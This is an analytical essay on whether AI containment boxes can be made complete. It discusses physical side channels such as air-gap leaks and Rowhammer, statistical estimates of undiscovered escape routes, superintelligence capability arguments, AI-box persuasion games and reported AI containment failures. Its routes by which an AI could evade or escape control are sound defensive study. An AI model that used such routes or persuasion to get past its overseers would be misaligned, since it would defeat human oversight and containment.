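A few results avoid this objection because the testers examined everything available. After 1951, US government engineers tested all their other cipher machines and found that every one radiated. Kim and colleagues found errors in 110 of 129 memory modules. These rates show that a weakness can be nearly everywhere before most people have heard of it. But in both cases the testers already knew what they were looking for. Nobody has measured how often a careful list omits an entire kind of weakness.

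A barrier with no reported leak may have held, may have leaked without anyone noticing, or may never have faced a serious attacker. Lampson pointed out that a leak generally leaves no sign. When the security company ESET (2021) reviewed the known malware for crossing air gaps, it found that several of the programs had been active for many years before anyone exposed them. Relying on reported leaks therefore creates bias in both directions, and there is no obvious way to work out which bias is larger.

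Only a modest version of premise 1 survives. One good counterexample is enough to refute the claim that competent people's lists are always complete, and there are several. But to say that a list is probably incomplete, we need to know how often such lists are incomplete, or have a reason that doesn't come from the stories. Lampson's doubt that anyone could rigorously identify every channel is such a reason, since it would apply no matter how many barriers had held. Yudkowsky's idea of a rich domain offers a similar reason. For someone who accepts either, the stories are illustrations, and it matters less that they are a biased sample.

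### Whether the supply is running out

Engineers have been finding leaks since 1943, and a computer can disturb its surroundings in a limited number of ways. Perhaps the early defenders met so many surprises because few leaks were known when they started.

*It looks like you're trying to take over the narrative*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that purpose-built teams and AI models would already have found and exploited any software or processor bugs at the very limit of what anyone could discover. Its reason is that a large part of the world's thinking power, human and machine, goes into looking for bugs in the Linux kernel and the common processor designs. It regards new exploits such as Spectre, which extracts secrets from a processor's guesses about what a program will do next, as very minor.

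The objection is strongest in the areas most researchers are studying. Vulnerable memory modules had been on sale for about four years when the 2014 Rowhammer paper came out, and nobody published Rowhammer bit flips on an NVIDIA card until eleven years after that. There were many skilled researchers in those years, but few of them had tested that hardware for that flaw.

Statisticians have a way to estimate whether a supply of new kinds is running out. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it while they were breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and biologists face the same problem when they wonder how many new species another season of trapping would bring. Take a catalogue of N finds and sort them into kinds. Let n₁ be the number of kinds that appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is then

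chance that the next find is of a new kind ≈ n₁ ÷ N

If we remove one find from the catalogue, the rest will include another of its kind unless that kind appeared only once. So n₁ of the N finds would have been new to a catalogue of all the others. If the next find comes from the same process as the earlier ones, its chance of being new is about n₁/N.

Consider an invented catalogue of 40 reports of data crossing an air gap. Somebody first sorts it by mechanism, so that noise from fans and noise from a screen's electronics count as different kinds, and 12 kinds appear only once. Somebody else sorts the same 40 reports by form of energy, into radio, sound, light, heat and so on, and only one kind appears once. One could also sort them much more finely or much more coarsely:

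| How the 40 reports are sorted | Kinds that appear once | Chance that the next report is of a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| By exact model of computer and receiver | 40 | 1.00 |
| By mechanism | 12 | 0.30 |
| By form of energy | 1 | 0.025 |
| As "something physical" | 0 | 0 |

The reports are the same in every row, but a person who thinks almost no surprises remain can correctly calculate 0.025, while a person who expects many more can correctly calculate 0.30. The word "unforeseen" raised the same difficulty earlier.

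The sensible rule for a defender is to count a discovery as new if the existing defences wouldn't stop it. In a room whose metal walls block all radio, another way to make a computer emit radio waves is not a new problem, so sorting channels by form of energy is about right. But if the defence was to remove the loudspeakers, sending data through fan noise is a new problem, even though fans and loudspeakers both make sound.

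Even with the sorting settled, the estimate of 0.025 depends on a single report. Without that report it would be zero, which nobody should believe. The estimate also covers only the chance that the next find is a new kind, not how many kinds remain. A thousand undiscovered kinds could together account for that 2.5% if each was rare enough.

The estimate also assumes that the next find comes from the same process as the others, but researchers don't choose channels at random. They get more credit for a new one than for a second report of an old one, so someone who has published on fan noise has a reason to try screens next. This fills the catalogue with kinds that appear only once, which makes the estimate too high. But a success also attracts follow-up work, which makes the estimate too low. For example, Guri used the memory bus again in RAMBO four years after AIR-FI.

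An adversary's choices are even less like a random draw, because someone trying to get out of a particular box looks for a route that this box leaves open. If the builders have blocked every kind of route in the catalogue, any route that works will be of a new kind, whether the estimate for the next published report is 0.30 or 0.025. The catalogue doesn't show whether such a route exists.

Counting the kinds of side channel also doesn't show how much each discovery matters. Schneier (2024), in *Side Channels Are Common*, reported a study in which the built-in microphones of PCs picked up faint traces of what the machines were computing. Researchers already knew that working computers leak information, and a catalogue sorted by form of energy would have had a category for the result. But the traces were carried in the audio of an ordinary voice call, so an attacker did not have to be near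 the machine. In one test the researchers stole a secret signing key from the other party to a call, and in another they detected which web page that person was loading. A player of an online shooting game could detect a hidden opponent from changes in the opponent's audio. The study concluded that people can no longer ignore physical side channels when they consider remote attacks. The result doesn't threaten air gaps, since a machine that can make calls doesn't have one, but it is a good example of a known kind of leak with a new consequence.

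The number of possible leaks isn't fixed either, because new equipment brings new ones, as it did when memory reached the frequency of Wi-Fi. Researchers will very probably keep publishing new mechanisms. They are less likely to find leaks through new forms of energy, since American analysts already knew about leaks through radio, power lines and sound in the 1950s, and most of those published since have been of the same kinds. Premise 2 is therefore fairly safe as a claim about mechanisms, but a good deal weaker as a claim about anything broader.

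### Human discoveries as a lower bound

People found everything in the catalogue with human intelligence and limited time. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds humans at every mental task, would do at least as well. Their institute, MIRI, explains why in *The Problem*, which describes a "minimum floor on capabilities" as a small nation of brilliant human scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed. In one week they would do 10,000 weeks of scientific work, or about 192 years. MIRI calls this a minimum because computers can be faster still, and because they might think and share information in better ways than people.

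The two men reason similarly from biology in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on their book's website. Living organisms are already feats of very small-scale engineering, so they give some idea of what an AI with more advanced science might build. In both cases, what already exists serves as a lower bound on what could exist.

The argument, applied to escape routes, is that such an AI could find at least the channels that people have found. This is easy to accept but shouldn't worry a careful defender much, because people have published those channels and the defender can read about them too. To surprise the defender, the AI has to find channels that people haven't, and MIRI's argument that it could relies on the AI's speed. Guri published his papers on BitWhisper and SmartAttack ten years apart. The nation of fast scientists would do ten years of thinking in about nine hours.

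There may not be much left to find. *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay about the limits of superintelligence, observes that people often assume, without saying so, that there is "ample headroom" above humans. It points out that even a system with unlimited thinking power would still have to obey the laws of physics. But it grants that there are reasons to believe in the headroom, since it would be a little suspicious if humans were already near the maximum.

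How much headroom there is must depend on the task, and tic-tac-toe has none. A clever AI can't make a memory bus emit more power than the current in its wires allows, though it might encode its message better and so use a weaker signal. There is probably most headroom in noticing that an overlooked part affects another part, because a modern computer has many parts and few people understand more than a few of them well. Rowhammer needed two groups of specialists to combine their knowledge, and a system that had read everything both groups had written might have done so sooner.

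Experiments are a more serious obstacle because they take time. MIRI concedes this, noting that a car that goes a hundred times faster would not let anyone shop for groceries a hundred times faster. In Guri's experiment, the receiving computer took 26 minutes to warm up by four degrees, which would feel like six months to scientists who think ten thousand times faster than we do. MIRI replies that smart thinkers find ways to need fewer tests. Space probe designers plan carefully and run cheap simulations because real tests are slow and expensive, and a fast AI could approach every test the same way. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that intelligence lets one learn more from each experiment.

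Searching for overlooked effects in simulation works well when the simulation includes the relevant physics, but Layzell's ten successful oscillators did not oscillate when simulated. An AI looking for effects that designers overlooked would often be relying on models made by designers who had overlooked the same effects. It could improve the models, but it would need measurements to do so.

Schneier (2021), in *When AIs Start Hacking*, takes a middle position. He thinks that "there will always be unanticipated hacks". People who know how Volkswagen's cars cheated in emissions tests can forbid an AI to cheat in that way, but they can't forbid ways they don't know about. He also thought that an AI could invent new hacks only if somebody formalised the rules of its environment and gave it a goal, and if it got feedback on how well it was doing. Developers now let language models run code in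 surroundings that nobody has fully formalised, so the condition about rules has weakened since he wrote. An AI that can plan may also need less feedback than a blind search does, though with no feedback at all it can only guess.

A boxed AI can check whether some escape routes work but not others. A program that flips bits in memory can read the memory afterwards to see whether it succeeded. A program that tries to send a radio signal across an air gap gets no feedback, because the only evidence is at a receiver outside. Bell's researcher had an oscilloscope and Layzell had a frequency meter, but an AI with no sensors can observe only its own execution. Human discoveries are thus a lower bound on what a superintelligence could find with a laboratory. Without one, it would have to work from published measurements and theory, which might be enough for a familiar type of machine but would be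 much less reliable for an effect that nobody had measured.

Premise 3 is therefore most convincing for faults inside the computer, because a faster and better informed searcher could run its own tests there. More intelligence would also help with signals that must reach somebody outside, but the usual examples give little indication of how much.

### From a route that exists to one that works

A route can exist without ever leading to an escape. The AI must find it, it must work on the particular machine, it must carry enough data, and nobody must notice in time to stop the escape. If, for illustration, each of these four conditions had an independent, even chance of being met, a route that certainly exists would have a 1 in 16 chance of leading to an escape.

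People who worry about superintelligence answer that it would need only one success. MIRI writes that such an AI could prepare and attempt many approaches at the same time. If there were 70 independent routes, each with only a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of them worked would be

1 − 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.5

But routes out of the same box are seldom independent. If no receiver is within range, every radio and sound channel fails, however many variants the AI can think of. If the operators switch the machine off at the first suspicious event, the AI doesn't get seventy attempts. The calculation is correct but can mislead in a well-run laboratory, where a few precautions may defeat most of the seventy routes together.

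The methods real intruders use are one indication of whether the unusual routes matter in practice. ESET examined 17 frameworks, sets of malicious programs that attackers had built over about fifteen years to get into air-gapped networks. All were for espionage, though at least one could also do sabotage, and all used USB drives to carry data in or out. ESET found no case, or even well-founded suspicion, of covert transmission by radio, sound, heat or any similar effect. People had alleged sightings, but no peer-reviewed analysis of one existed.

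In most cases, the attackers first infected a computer connected to the internet and waited for somebody to carry a drive from it to the isolated network. In a few, all the evidence suggested that someone on site carried the drive for them. About half of the frameworks could bring data out but gave the attackers no way to send in new commands. Guri (2021), in *USBCulprit*, described malware that can cross an air gap as a rare find. The malware he analyzed, which the security firm Kaspersky had reported the year before, also used USB drives.

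None of the 17 frameworks used a covert physical channel, so these channels are probably rare among the attacks that people detect. If one in six such frameworks used one, a random sample of 17 would contain no such channel only about 4.5% of the time. But ESET acknowledges that it might have missed some attacks, because security companies discover new malware largely through reports that their products send from customers' computers, and an air-gapped machine sends no such reports. The study also looked only at malicious software, so it would not have counted a spy who picked up signals from an unmodified screen, as van Eck did. And an investigator can examine suspicious files left on a drive, but not a radio signal that has stopped.

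ESET concluded that defenders should first block what real attackers have been doing, then turn to techniques that nobody has been caught using. Alexis Dorais-Joncas, an ESET researcher, said in the company's announcement of the study that an air gap does not stop intruders from preying on "outdated systems or poor employee habits".

According to OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI containment failures they reported in 2026 involved ordinary weaknesses in software and in how people had configured test environments and networks.

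Like the lack of real Rowhammer attacks, this record mainly shows which routes were easiest for attackers. We can infer little from it about what a program would try in a box whose builders had closed all those routes.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't rest their case on unusual physics. If Anyone Builds It points out that companies train their AIs on computers connected to the internet, and that the limits they put on what an AI's code may do fail regularly. It also describes a game in which Yudkowsky played an AI in a private chat and another person played the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper staked $20 and Yudkowsky staked nothing, and by his own account he persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out. One game between two humans is weak evidence about AIs, but it concerned the permitted channel, as most of their argument does. While such routes remain open, one more undiscovered physical route adds very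 little danger. It would matter for a box whose builders had closed all the other routes, but few companies are trying to build one.

### What evidence could count against the argument

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory about AI motives that no observation could contradict. The theory is that AIs trained by present methods will have alien preferences and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. The critics want falsifiable predictions about earlier and weaker systems, and they say the theory makes none. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an example of a hostile superintelligence. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everybody, they write, but nobody should take that idea seriously without specific evidence.

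They do not discuss escape routes, but part of their complaint applies here. One discovery can prove that a system has a route nobody had found, but no number of failed searches can disprove it. It follows that one discovery can also refute the claim that a list of routes is complete, though nothing can quite prove that claim. A biologist who says that a forest contains another species of beetle is making the same kind of claim as someone who says there is another route. Nobody calls the biologist unscientific, because collectors have often found new beetles and further trapping can make the claim more or less likely, even if it never settles it.

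The argument about escape routes is also supported by a record of real cases involving weaker searchers, which Barnett and colleagues find missing from the argument about motives. A prediction in 2014 that ordinary researchers would keep finding ways around the defences against Rowhammer could have failed, but it came true several times. The comparison with the cookies doesn't fit well here either, because hardly any cookies are poisoned, while every cipher machine the government tested after 1951 leaked.

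The charge does apply to one way of using the argument. Suppose a team attacks a box for a year and fails, then a second team fails too, and each time the reply is that a smarter attacker would have succeeded. No result can then lower anyone's estimate of how many escape routes remain. MIRI comes close to this when it writes that we could anticipate a hundred novel attacks by a superintelligence and "still not have scratched the surface". That may be true, but if so, neither MIRI nor a defender can learn anything about how many attacks remain by listing a hundred.

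People who believe that many routes remain could make riskier predictions. "Somebody will publish a new channel next year" is almost certain to come true, because nearly any paper describes a new channel if the categories are narrow enough. "Within five years somebody will get data out of a computer by a form of energy that no paper had used before 2027" could easily fail. If predictions like this kept failing while researchers kept trying, we would have good reason to think that few unused forms of energy remained. Everyone would have to agree on the categories beforehand, or they would end up arguing about those instead.

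Comparing independent searches could also provide evidence of whether more routes remain. Suppose two teams examine the same machine without talking to each other, and each lists 20 routes. If 19 routes are on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 20 ÷ 19, or about 21, and the teams have found nearly all of them. If only four are on both, the estimate is 20 × 20 ÷ 4 = 100. The teams have found 36 of these, so about 64 are missing. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

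The method assumes that the two teams don't overlook the same escape routes. Two teams of sandbox designers in 2010 might have produced almost identical lists, and both would have left out Rowhammer. So a small overlap is good evidence that a list is incomplete, but a large overlap is weaker evidence that it is complete. A large overlap would be stronger evidence if one team were programmers and the other made memory chips.

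Barnett and colleagues would look to experience with weaker AIs. They argue that a long continuum separates a powerless system from one that could take over the world, and that developers can observe and correct problems along the way, as engineers did with cars and planes, so that each generation of AI tests the box for the next. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares counter that a gap separates the time when an AI is too weak to resist from the time when it would succeed, and that whatever engineers have learned before the gap has to work after it "on the first try".

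For AI boxes, much of this disagreement is about whether stronger AIs would look for escape routes in the same places as weaker ones. A weaker AI that escapes has found a real flaw, which the developers can fix, but its failure to escape is reassuring only if the next system would mostly try the same things a little more skilfully. The Sussex experiments give some reason to doubt that it would, because a blind search settled on circuits that an engineer would have rejected immediately.

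## What people learn from being shown an example

A story can only describe an escape route that people have already found, so a listener can block that route without drawing the general lesson. Psychologists have studied how often this happens only indirectly, in experiments about tumours, coffee cups and cars that won't start.

### The case for keeping examples secret

Yudkowsky doubted the value of examples enough to withhold his own. Before he played a boxed AI in private chats, he and the other player agreed that neither would reveal what they said. He explained that if he won, he didn't want to deal with people who said they "would have done it differently". The chats tested persuasion, but his reason applies equally to examples such as radio leaks and flipped bits.

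Aegeus, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, suspected the same motive in a story about an AI takeover that never explained how the AI became so powerful. Aegeus thought the author might have feared that readers would resolve not to fall for that particular strategy "instead of noticing the general problem", but didn't much like the idea. Such stories start with plausible near-future developments and end with an AI that can remake the world, and readers most want to know how it gets from one to the other. This was the third time Aegeus had seen an author skip that step.

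Secrecy also makes people suspicious. In an online discussion of the box games, one participant wondered whether the AI side had ever really won, since nobody could recall a published transcript in which the gatekeeper lost. Others suggested more innocently that winning gatekeepers like to show off, while the best AI players may be the ones who insist on secrecy beforehand. The public record of these games is therefore mostly failed escapes, unlike the published work on side channels, which mostly reports successes.

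Secrecy also doesn't stop people from thinking of particular examples. Some people who heard that Yudkowsky had won guessed that he had threatened to destroy the world or offered the gatekeeper a trillion dollars. These were weak examples because, as he pointed out, a gatekeeper could simply refuse. His second opponent already knew that the first had let him out, but said that this proved nothing and that he still couldn't imagine any argument that would work on him. That is only one person, but it suggests that hearing about a surprise without the details may not teach the general lesson either.

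The practical argument against secrecy is that published transcripts would train future gatekeepers. One participant in the discussion said that if anybody ever built such an AI, the people guarding it should study the earlier games, because this would make the AI's job harder. The argument is even stronger for physical channels, because removing a computer's loudspeakers stops it from leaking data through them, while a gatekeeper who has read every transcript may still give in to a new argument. Secrecy about leaking cipher machines had left almost everyone outside governments unprepared for van Eck's demonstration.

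Publishing an example has a definite benefit, because people can block that route. The argument for secrecy holds only if people learn nothing from the example about the remaining routes, or become overconfident after hearing it.

### Moving before the details arrive

In late 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed a related problem in an online conversation about how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. Yudkowsky thought it would be a mistake to explain his model of how humans came to differ from chimpanzees, so Ngo asked how he proposed to proceed. Yudkowsky thought publishing a theory about how to build a very capable AI would be harmful if the theory was true, while an argument based on it would be unsound if it was false.

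To get around this, he asked people to change their minds before hearing the details. He had often learned something specific about one subject, changed his view of another, and realised afterwards that almost any specific knowledge would have pushed him in the same direction. His example was an estimate of how much computation a human-level AI would need, based on a comparison with the brain. People know a lot about how brains and computers use electrical power, so they can see that they can't infer much about one's power use from the other's. He thought the comparison of computation looked reasonable only because people know much less about how either produces intelligence, and he likened it to matching "an unknown key to an unknown lock". He added that people basically never made these predictable changes of mind in advance when he pointed them out.

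The principle behind this follows from probability theory. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 30% chance that her list of escape routes is incomplete. She also thinks there is an even chance that next year's research will include a route she has missed. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 70%, and if it doesn't, she will settle on 40%. Her estimate today should be the average of the two, weighted by their chances:

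0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%

A designer can't consistently put the chance that her list of channels is incomplete at 30% if she expects to end up above 30% whatever happens. If hearing about surprising channels always makes designers less sure of their lists, they should be less sure now, before they hear about the next one.

Ngo answered that learning the details had made him less convinced. He had once found it fairly convincing that AI would advance suddenly because humans had done so, by evolutionary standards. After looking into the human case, he thought the change was partly due to a sharp shift in culture, which AI training would not include. Yudkowsky replied that other factors would apply to AIs but not humans. For instance, people can't enlarge a brain or connect several together, but they can run more and more of an AI. Ngo said that looking into this argument had also made him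 believe it less, because it was hard at the time to make a trained neural network use more computation.

Soares, who was moderating, asked Yudkowsky to withdraw or clarify his claim. Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to turn it into an argument about exactly what Ngo cared about, and that he had only been suggesting one way past the dilemma. Developers have since built models that use extra computation while working on an answer, so one of the details that reassured Ngo was temporary. But Ngo was right that knowing there are details isn't enough to tell which conclusion they will support.

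An example of an escape route can change a designer's mind about whether her list of routes is complete and about how dangerous that particular route is. Learning that a computer's memory can act as a radio transmitter should make her less confident that the list is complete. She should worry less about that route once she learns how poorly an ordinary Wi-Fi adapter receives the signal. Studying the details had also made the engineer who objected to Rowhammer being used as a trump card less worried. It is not a mistake to become less confident in the list or less worried about the route. A designer who hears only that the channel exists will probably overestimate its danger, while one who studies it closely may be reassured about the channel and forget that her list may still be incomplete.

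### The missing branches of a fault tree

Yudkowsky's remark that people don't move in advance came from his own experience, but psychologists have measured how well people allow for things missing from a list. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) sorted the possible reasons a car won't start into a branching diagram. The full version had seven main branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and the last was "all other problems". People imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

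Other people saw a version with three of the branches missing: the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The causes on those branches now belonged under "all other problems", so that figure should have risen by the missing branches' total. In one comparison, people with the full tree put about 8 failures in 100 under "all other problems" and 39 under those three branches. People who didn't see the three branches should therefore have put about 47 under "all other problems", but they put 14. They had noticed only about a sixth of what was missing and had spread the rest over the branches they could still see.

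Experienced mechanics did better, but their figure for "all other problems" still rose only about half as much as it should have. They knew that cars have ignition systems, and would presumably have agreed at once if someone had pointed out that the diagram didn't include one.

One explanation is that people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call availability. Another is that the categories are ambiguous, so someone may count an ignition fault under "other engine problems" when the tree has no branch for it. A third is that people trust the tree because it looks like experts made it. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three, partly by varying how credible the story behind the tree was. They concluded that availability was a broad threat to estimates of this kind and that ambiguity could add to that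 threat.

This experiment is the most direct evidence for the pessimistic view of lists. The diagram had a branch for whatever it had left out, much like the "none of the above" outcome that Karni and Vierø added to their theory of choice, but people still gave that branch too little weight. A security team that adds a line for "unknown channels" to its risk assessment will probably underweight it too. The participants also had an easier task than the team, because everything missing from the diagram was familiar.

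Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it in two. Someone who has read five papers about radio leaks and one about heat may therefore overrate radio just because it takes up more lines on the list.

The study shows that people who look at an incomplete list underestimate what is missing. But it doesn't directly test the secrecy argument, because nobody in it was told about an earlier diagram that had left something out. Hearing about one might have made them more careful.

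### One story about a fortress

Other research has examined whether people can apply a solution they have learned to a problem that looks quite different. *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) used a puzzle about a doctor whose patient has an inoperable tumour. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, and a weak ray would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so they meet at the tumour.

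Beforehand, some students read about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. Many roads led to it, but all had mines that a large force would set off. He divided his army into small groups, sent each down a different road, and had them arrive at the same time. The table shows how many people found the converging-rays solution in the main experiments, counting partial solutions.

| What people had read | Told that it might help? | Found the solution |
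|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 8% of 50 |
| The fortress story | Yes | 76% of 47 |
| A similar story about a parade | Yes | 49% of 45 |
| The fortress story and two irrelevant ones, memorised | Yes | 92% of 12 |
| The fortress story and two irrelevant ones, memorised | No | 20% of 15 |
| The fortress story alone, memorised | No | 41% of 17 |

The hint made a large difference, although it only said that one of the stories might be useful, not which one or how. People who got no hint remembered the fortress story just as well, so memory doesn't explain the difference. Twelve of those 15 people said it hadn't occurred to them to use any of the stories. The groups were small, but Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that the hint helped significantly. Pedone et al. (2001) report that in this research, typically about 10% of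 people solve the problem with no story, 30% solve it with a story that looks very different from the problem, and roughly another 50% solve it after a hint.

Three of the people without a hint said afterwards that they had used the fortress story, but only one of them found the solution. Another wrote that the story had shown "a unique way to attack a problem" by methods that weren't obvious. That lesson is true but very general, and it didn't help that person solve the tumour problem. It is close to the lesson that people who tell side-channel stories want to teach.

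The parade story shows that people can also match the wrong features. The general divides his army in the same way, but only so that everyone in the country can see part of the parade. The parade story helped fewer people solve the doctor's problem than the attack story did, presumably because the general's reason for dividing his army no longer resembled the doctor's reason for dividing the rays. A story about removing loudspeakers could mislead in the same way if the listener remembers what the engineers did but forgets why.

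In another experiment, students had to solve the general's problem themselves before they saw the doctor's, and they carried bad solutions over about as readily as good ones. Of the 22 who thought of sending small groups down different roads, nine went on to suggest rays from different directions. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups down one road in succession, ten went on to suggest spreading the rays over time, which doesn't work because the healthy tissue receives as much radiation as the tumour.

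Struggling with a problem first may help people learn from an example, but the evidence is mixed. Gick and Holyoak gave 20 people ten minutes with the tumour puzzle before they read the fortress story. Two solved it in that time, and another seven (35%) solved it after reading the story without a hint, about the same rate as for people who read the story first. In Christensen and Schunn (2005), participants left several puzzles unsolved and later came across useful clues among other tasks, and many noticed the connection without being told. An engineer who has already tried to seal a room may therefore get more from a story about a leak than someone who reads it out of general interest.

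### Two stories, compared

Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, gave people a single story and either asked them to summarise it, stated its underlying principle, or showed them a diagram. None of these helped much. People did better when they read two stories with the same solution and described what the stories had in common, because many then worked out the principle for themselves. The statements and diagrams also became very helpful when people read two stories.

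Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) found that people who drew a better general rule from two stories were more likely to solve a new problem with it.

To benefit from having two examples, people have to compare them. In *Learning and Transfer*, Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003) taught negotiation to novices using written cases. People who compared two cases were much more likely to later use the strategy the cases taught than people who studied the same two cases separately, and more help with the comparison increased the effect. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison the best-established way to get people to apply a principle to new material.

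*Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) combined the results of 57 experiments, some in classrooms. On average, people who compared cases scored half a standard deviation higher than people who studied the material in other ways, including one case at a time. If scores are normally distributed, the average person who compared cases did better than about 69% of the others. The benefit was greater when teachers asked for similarities between the cases and when they explained the principle after the comparison. It was also greater when the test came immediately. That is less encouraging, because a designer may not need the lesson until years after reading about fan noise.

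Comparing examples does not guarantee that people will solve a new problem that has the same solution. In one set of experiments, only about half of the university students solved one even after comparing three earlier problems.

It is less clear which examples people should compare to learn about escape routes. The converging rays and the converging soldiers share a definite plan. The similarity between a radio leak, a flipped bit and a receiver made of ten transistors is more abstract, which is that a physical effect missing from the designers' description turned out to matter. People who compare three radio leaks will probably learn a good rule about radio. They might learn the wider rule by comparing a radio leak with a flipped bit, but the two look so different that without help they may find nothing useful in common.

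### Ideas that an example crowds out

For a defender, whether an example stops people from thinking of other answers matters as much as whether it leads them to the right one. In Gick and Holyoak's experiment with the parade, people who had read no story offered an average of 2.12 other ideas for treating the tumour, while those who had read the fortress story offered 1.17. Without a story, 28% of people suggested making the healthy tissue less sensitive to the rays or protecting it in some way, but only 2% did so after reading the fortress story.

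This may be only because people who have found a good answer have less reason to go on, although the instructions asked them to write down every idea they considered, including those they later rejected. Someone listing the ways out of an isolated system doesn't have that reason to stop, because they still need to find the others after finding one.

Engineers show a similar effect when they design things. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* describes the classic experiment, which David Jansson and Steven Smith published in 1991. All the participants received a written design problem, and half of them also saw a drawing of an example solution. Across four different problems, people who had seen the drawing used its features unusually often in their own designs. One problem was to design a spill-proof coffee cup. The instructions ruled out straws and mouthpieces, but the example had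 both, and people who saw it still used them more often than people who didn't.

Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015) combined 43 design studies in *Fixation or inspiration?*. Seeing an example led people to produce more ideas resembling it and to cover fewer categories, but their ideas were more novel. People seemed to explore a narrower range of ideas more thoroughly.

Exploring variations on one example at the expense of other ideas suits an attacker better than a defender. An attacker needs only one new idea, and it can be a variation on fan noise. A defender who thinks of six clever variations on fan noise but never considers the power cable has done worse than one with a single dull idea about each.

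The type of example may matter. Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011) proposed in *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design* that restrictive examples hold people back, while expansive examples stimulate them. A restrictive example fits people's usual conception of the thing they are designing, and an expansive one changes that conception. By this definition, a louder or faster loudspeaker channel would be restrictive. The evolved radio might be expansive, because it turns the circuit board from something that holds the circuit into part of the circuit. But whether an example is expansive presumably depends on who hears it, since a radio engineer wouldn't find it strange that a strip of copper can act as an aerial.

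The sizes of these effects are uncertain. *Inspiration and fixation*, a review that concentrated on 25 experiments with a similar design, found that researchers had varied 14 features of the examples and the task. Even among these studies, methods and results differed widely.

### Why a known channel looks obvious

People who say they "would have done it differently" may be overestimating what they would have known. In 1975 Fischhoff gave students an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely various outcomes had been. He told some of the students that a particular outcome had occurred, and they rated it more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. Psychologists call this hindsight bias.

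People can also misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

The same bias may weaken a story about an escape route. Listeners may conclude that the people who removed the loudspeakers and forgot the fans were careless. They would then learn that careless people make incomplete lists. Since most people don't think of themselves as careless, they may not doubt their own lists.

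Slovic and Fischhoff later found that asking people to explain how a different result might have come about weakened hindsight bias. A storyteller can do something similar by including competent people's reasons for dismissing the route. A version that leaves out the Signal Corps officers' doubts, or the reviewers who turned down the Rowhammer paper, makes the mistake look easier to avoid than it was.

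### Catalogues of threats

Security teams often work from catalogues, which are long lists of known threats and the measures against them, rather than from a single story. A few researchers have tested whether catalogues help. In a 2015 study, Martina de Gramatica, Katsiaryna Labunets and colleagues asked professionals in air traffic management to assess the security risks of a system. Those who were not security specialists but had a catalogue identified threats and countermeasures of the same quality as security specialists who worked without one.

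This result favours checklists, because a catalogue gave ordinary professionals much of what specialists know from memory. A catalogue should therefore help with a grade 2 surprise, where somebody knew about the route but the designer didn't. Non-specialists worried that a catalogue would be hard to navigate, particularly if it was long and general. Specialists liked having a common vocabulary and being able to check that they had forgotten nothing.

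A catalogue can only show people that they haven't missed anything listed in it. They may still have missed something that isn't listed, and the fault-tree results suggest that they will easily forget this and that experience will help only partly. The study with the air traffic professionals couldn't show whether the participants forgot it, because it compared the quality of what they found, not their estimates of what they had missed.

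Another approach is to give people broad categories instead of a long list. Microsoft's STRIDE method has six, including tampering and the disclosure of information, and analysts consider how each could apply to every part of a system. Riccardo Scandariato, Kim Wuyts and Wouter Joosen observed 57 master's students in computer science using it. Most of the threats the students reported were valid, but they overlooked many that the researchers considered present. No comparison group worked without the categories, so the study doesn't show whether the students would have missed more on their own. It does show that people given a category such as "disclosure of information" still have to think of specific examples, such as the printer queue, themselves.

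### What this predicts for three readers

Applying these results to stories about escape routes takes some extrapolation. Most of the participants were students who spent a short time on puzzles with known answers, whereas the designer of an isolated system may have months, colleagues and a strong reason to be careful. The research on analogies also measured whether people could find a solution, and only the fault-tree experiments came close to measuring whether people became less confident that they had found all of them.

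With those reservations, a reader who hears about one channel, such as data sent by loudspeaker, will probably remember it and block it. Perhaps a third of readers will apply the idea, without prompting, to something that looks different, such as a flipped bit. Readers may also think of fewer unrelated routes than if they had heard nothing. This is roughly what the secrecy argument predicts, but storytellers can easily help by saying that the example is relevant to other problems. A plain hint of this kind made a very large difference in the laboratory.

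Someone who reads about several different channels will do better only if they compare them. If the writer simply lists loudspeakers, fans and heat, readers may deal with each in turn and finish with three precautions and more confidence than before. If the writer asks what the designers overlooked in all three cases, more readers should notice that each time it was a part of the machine the designers thought was irrelevant to its data.

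Readers are most likely to learn from examples if they compare several unlike channels and then hear the principle the channels share. But the principle has to be specific enough to use. "There are always ways out" is true but too general to help, like the remark about unique ways to attack a problem. From "Any part whose behaviour depends on the data may reveal the data", a reader at least knows to examine the parts. Even then, readers may only get better at finding channels. They could add ten more to the list and, like the mechanics, still underestimate the chance that they have missed another.

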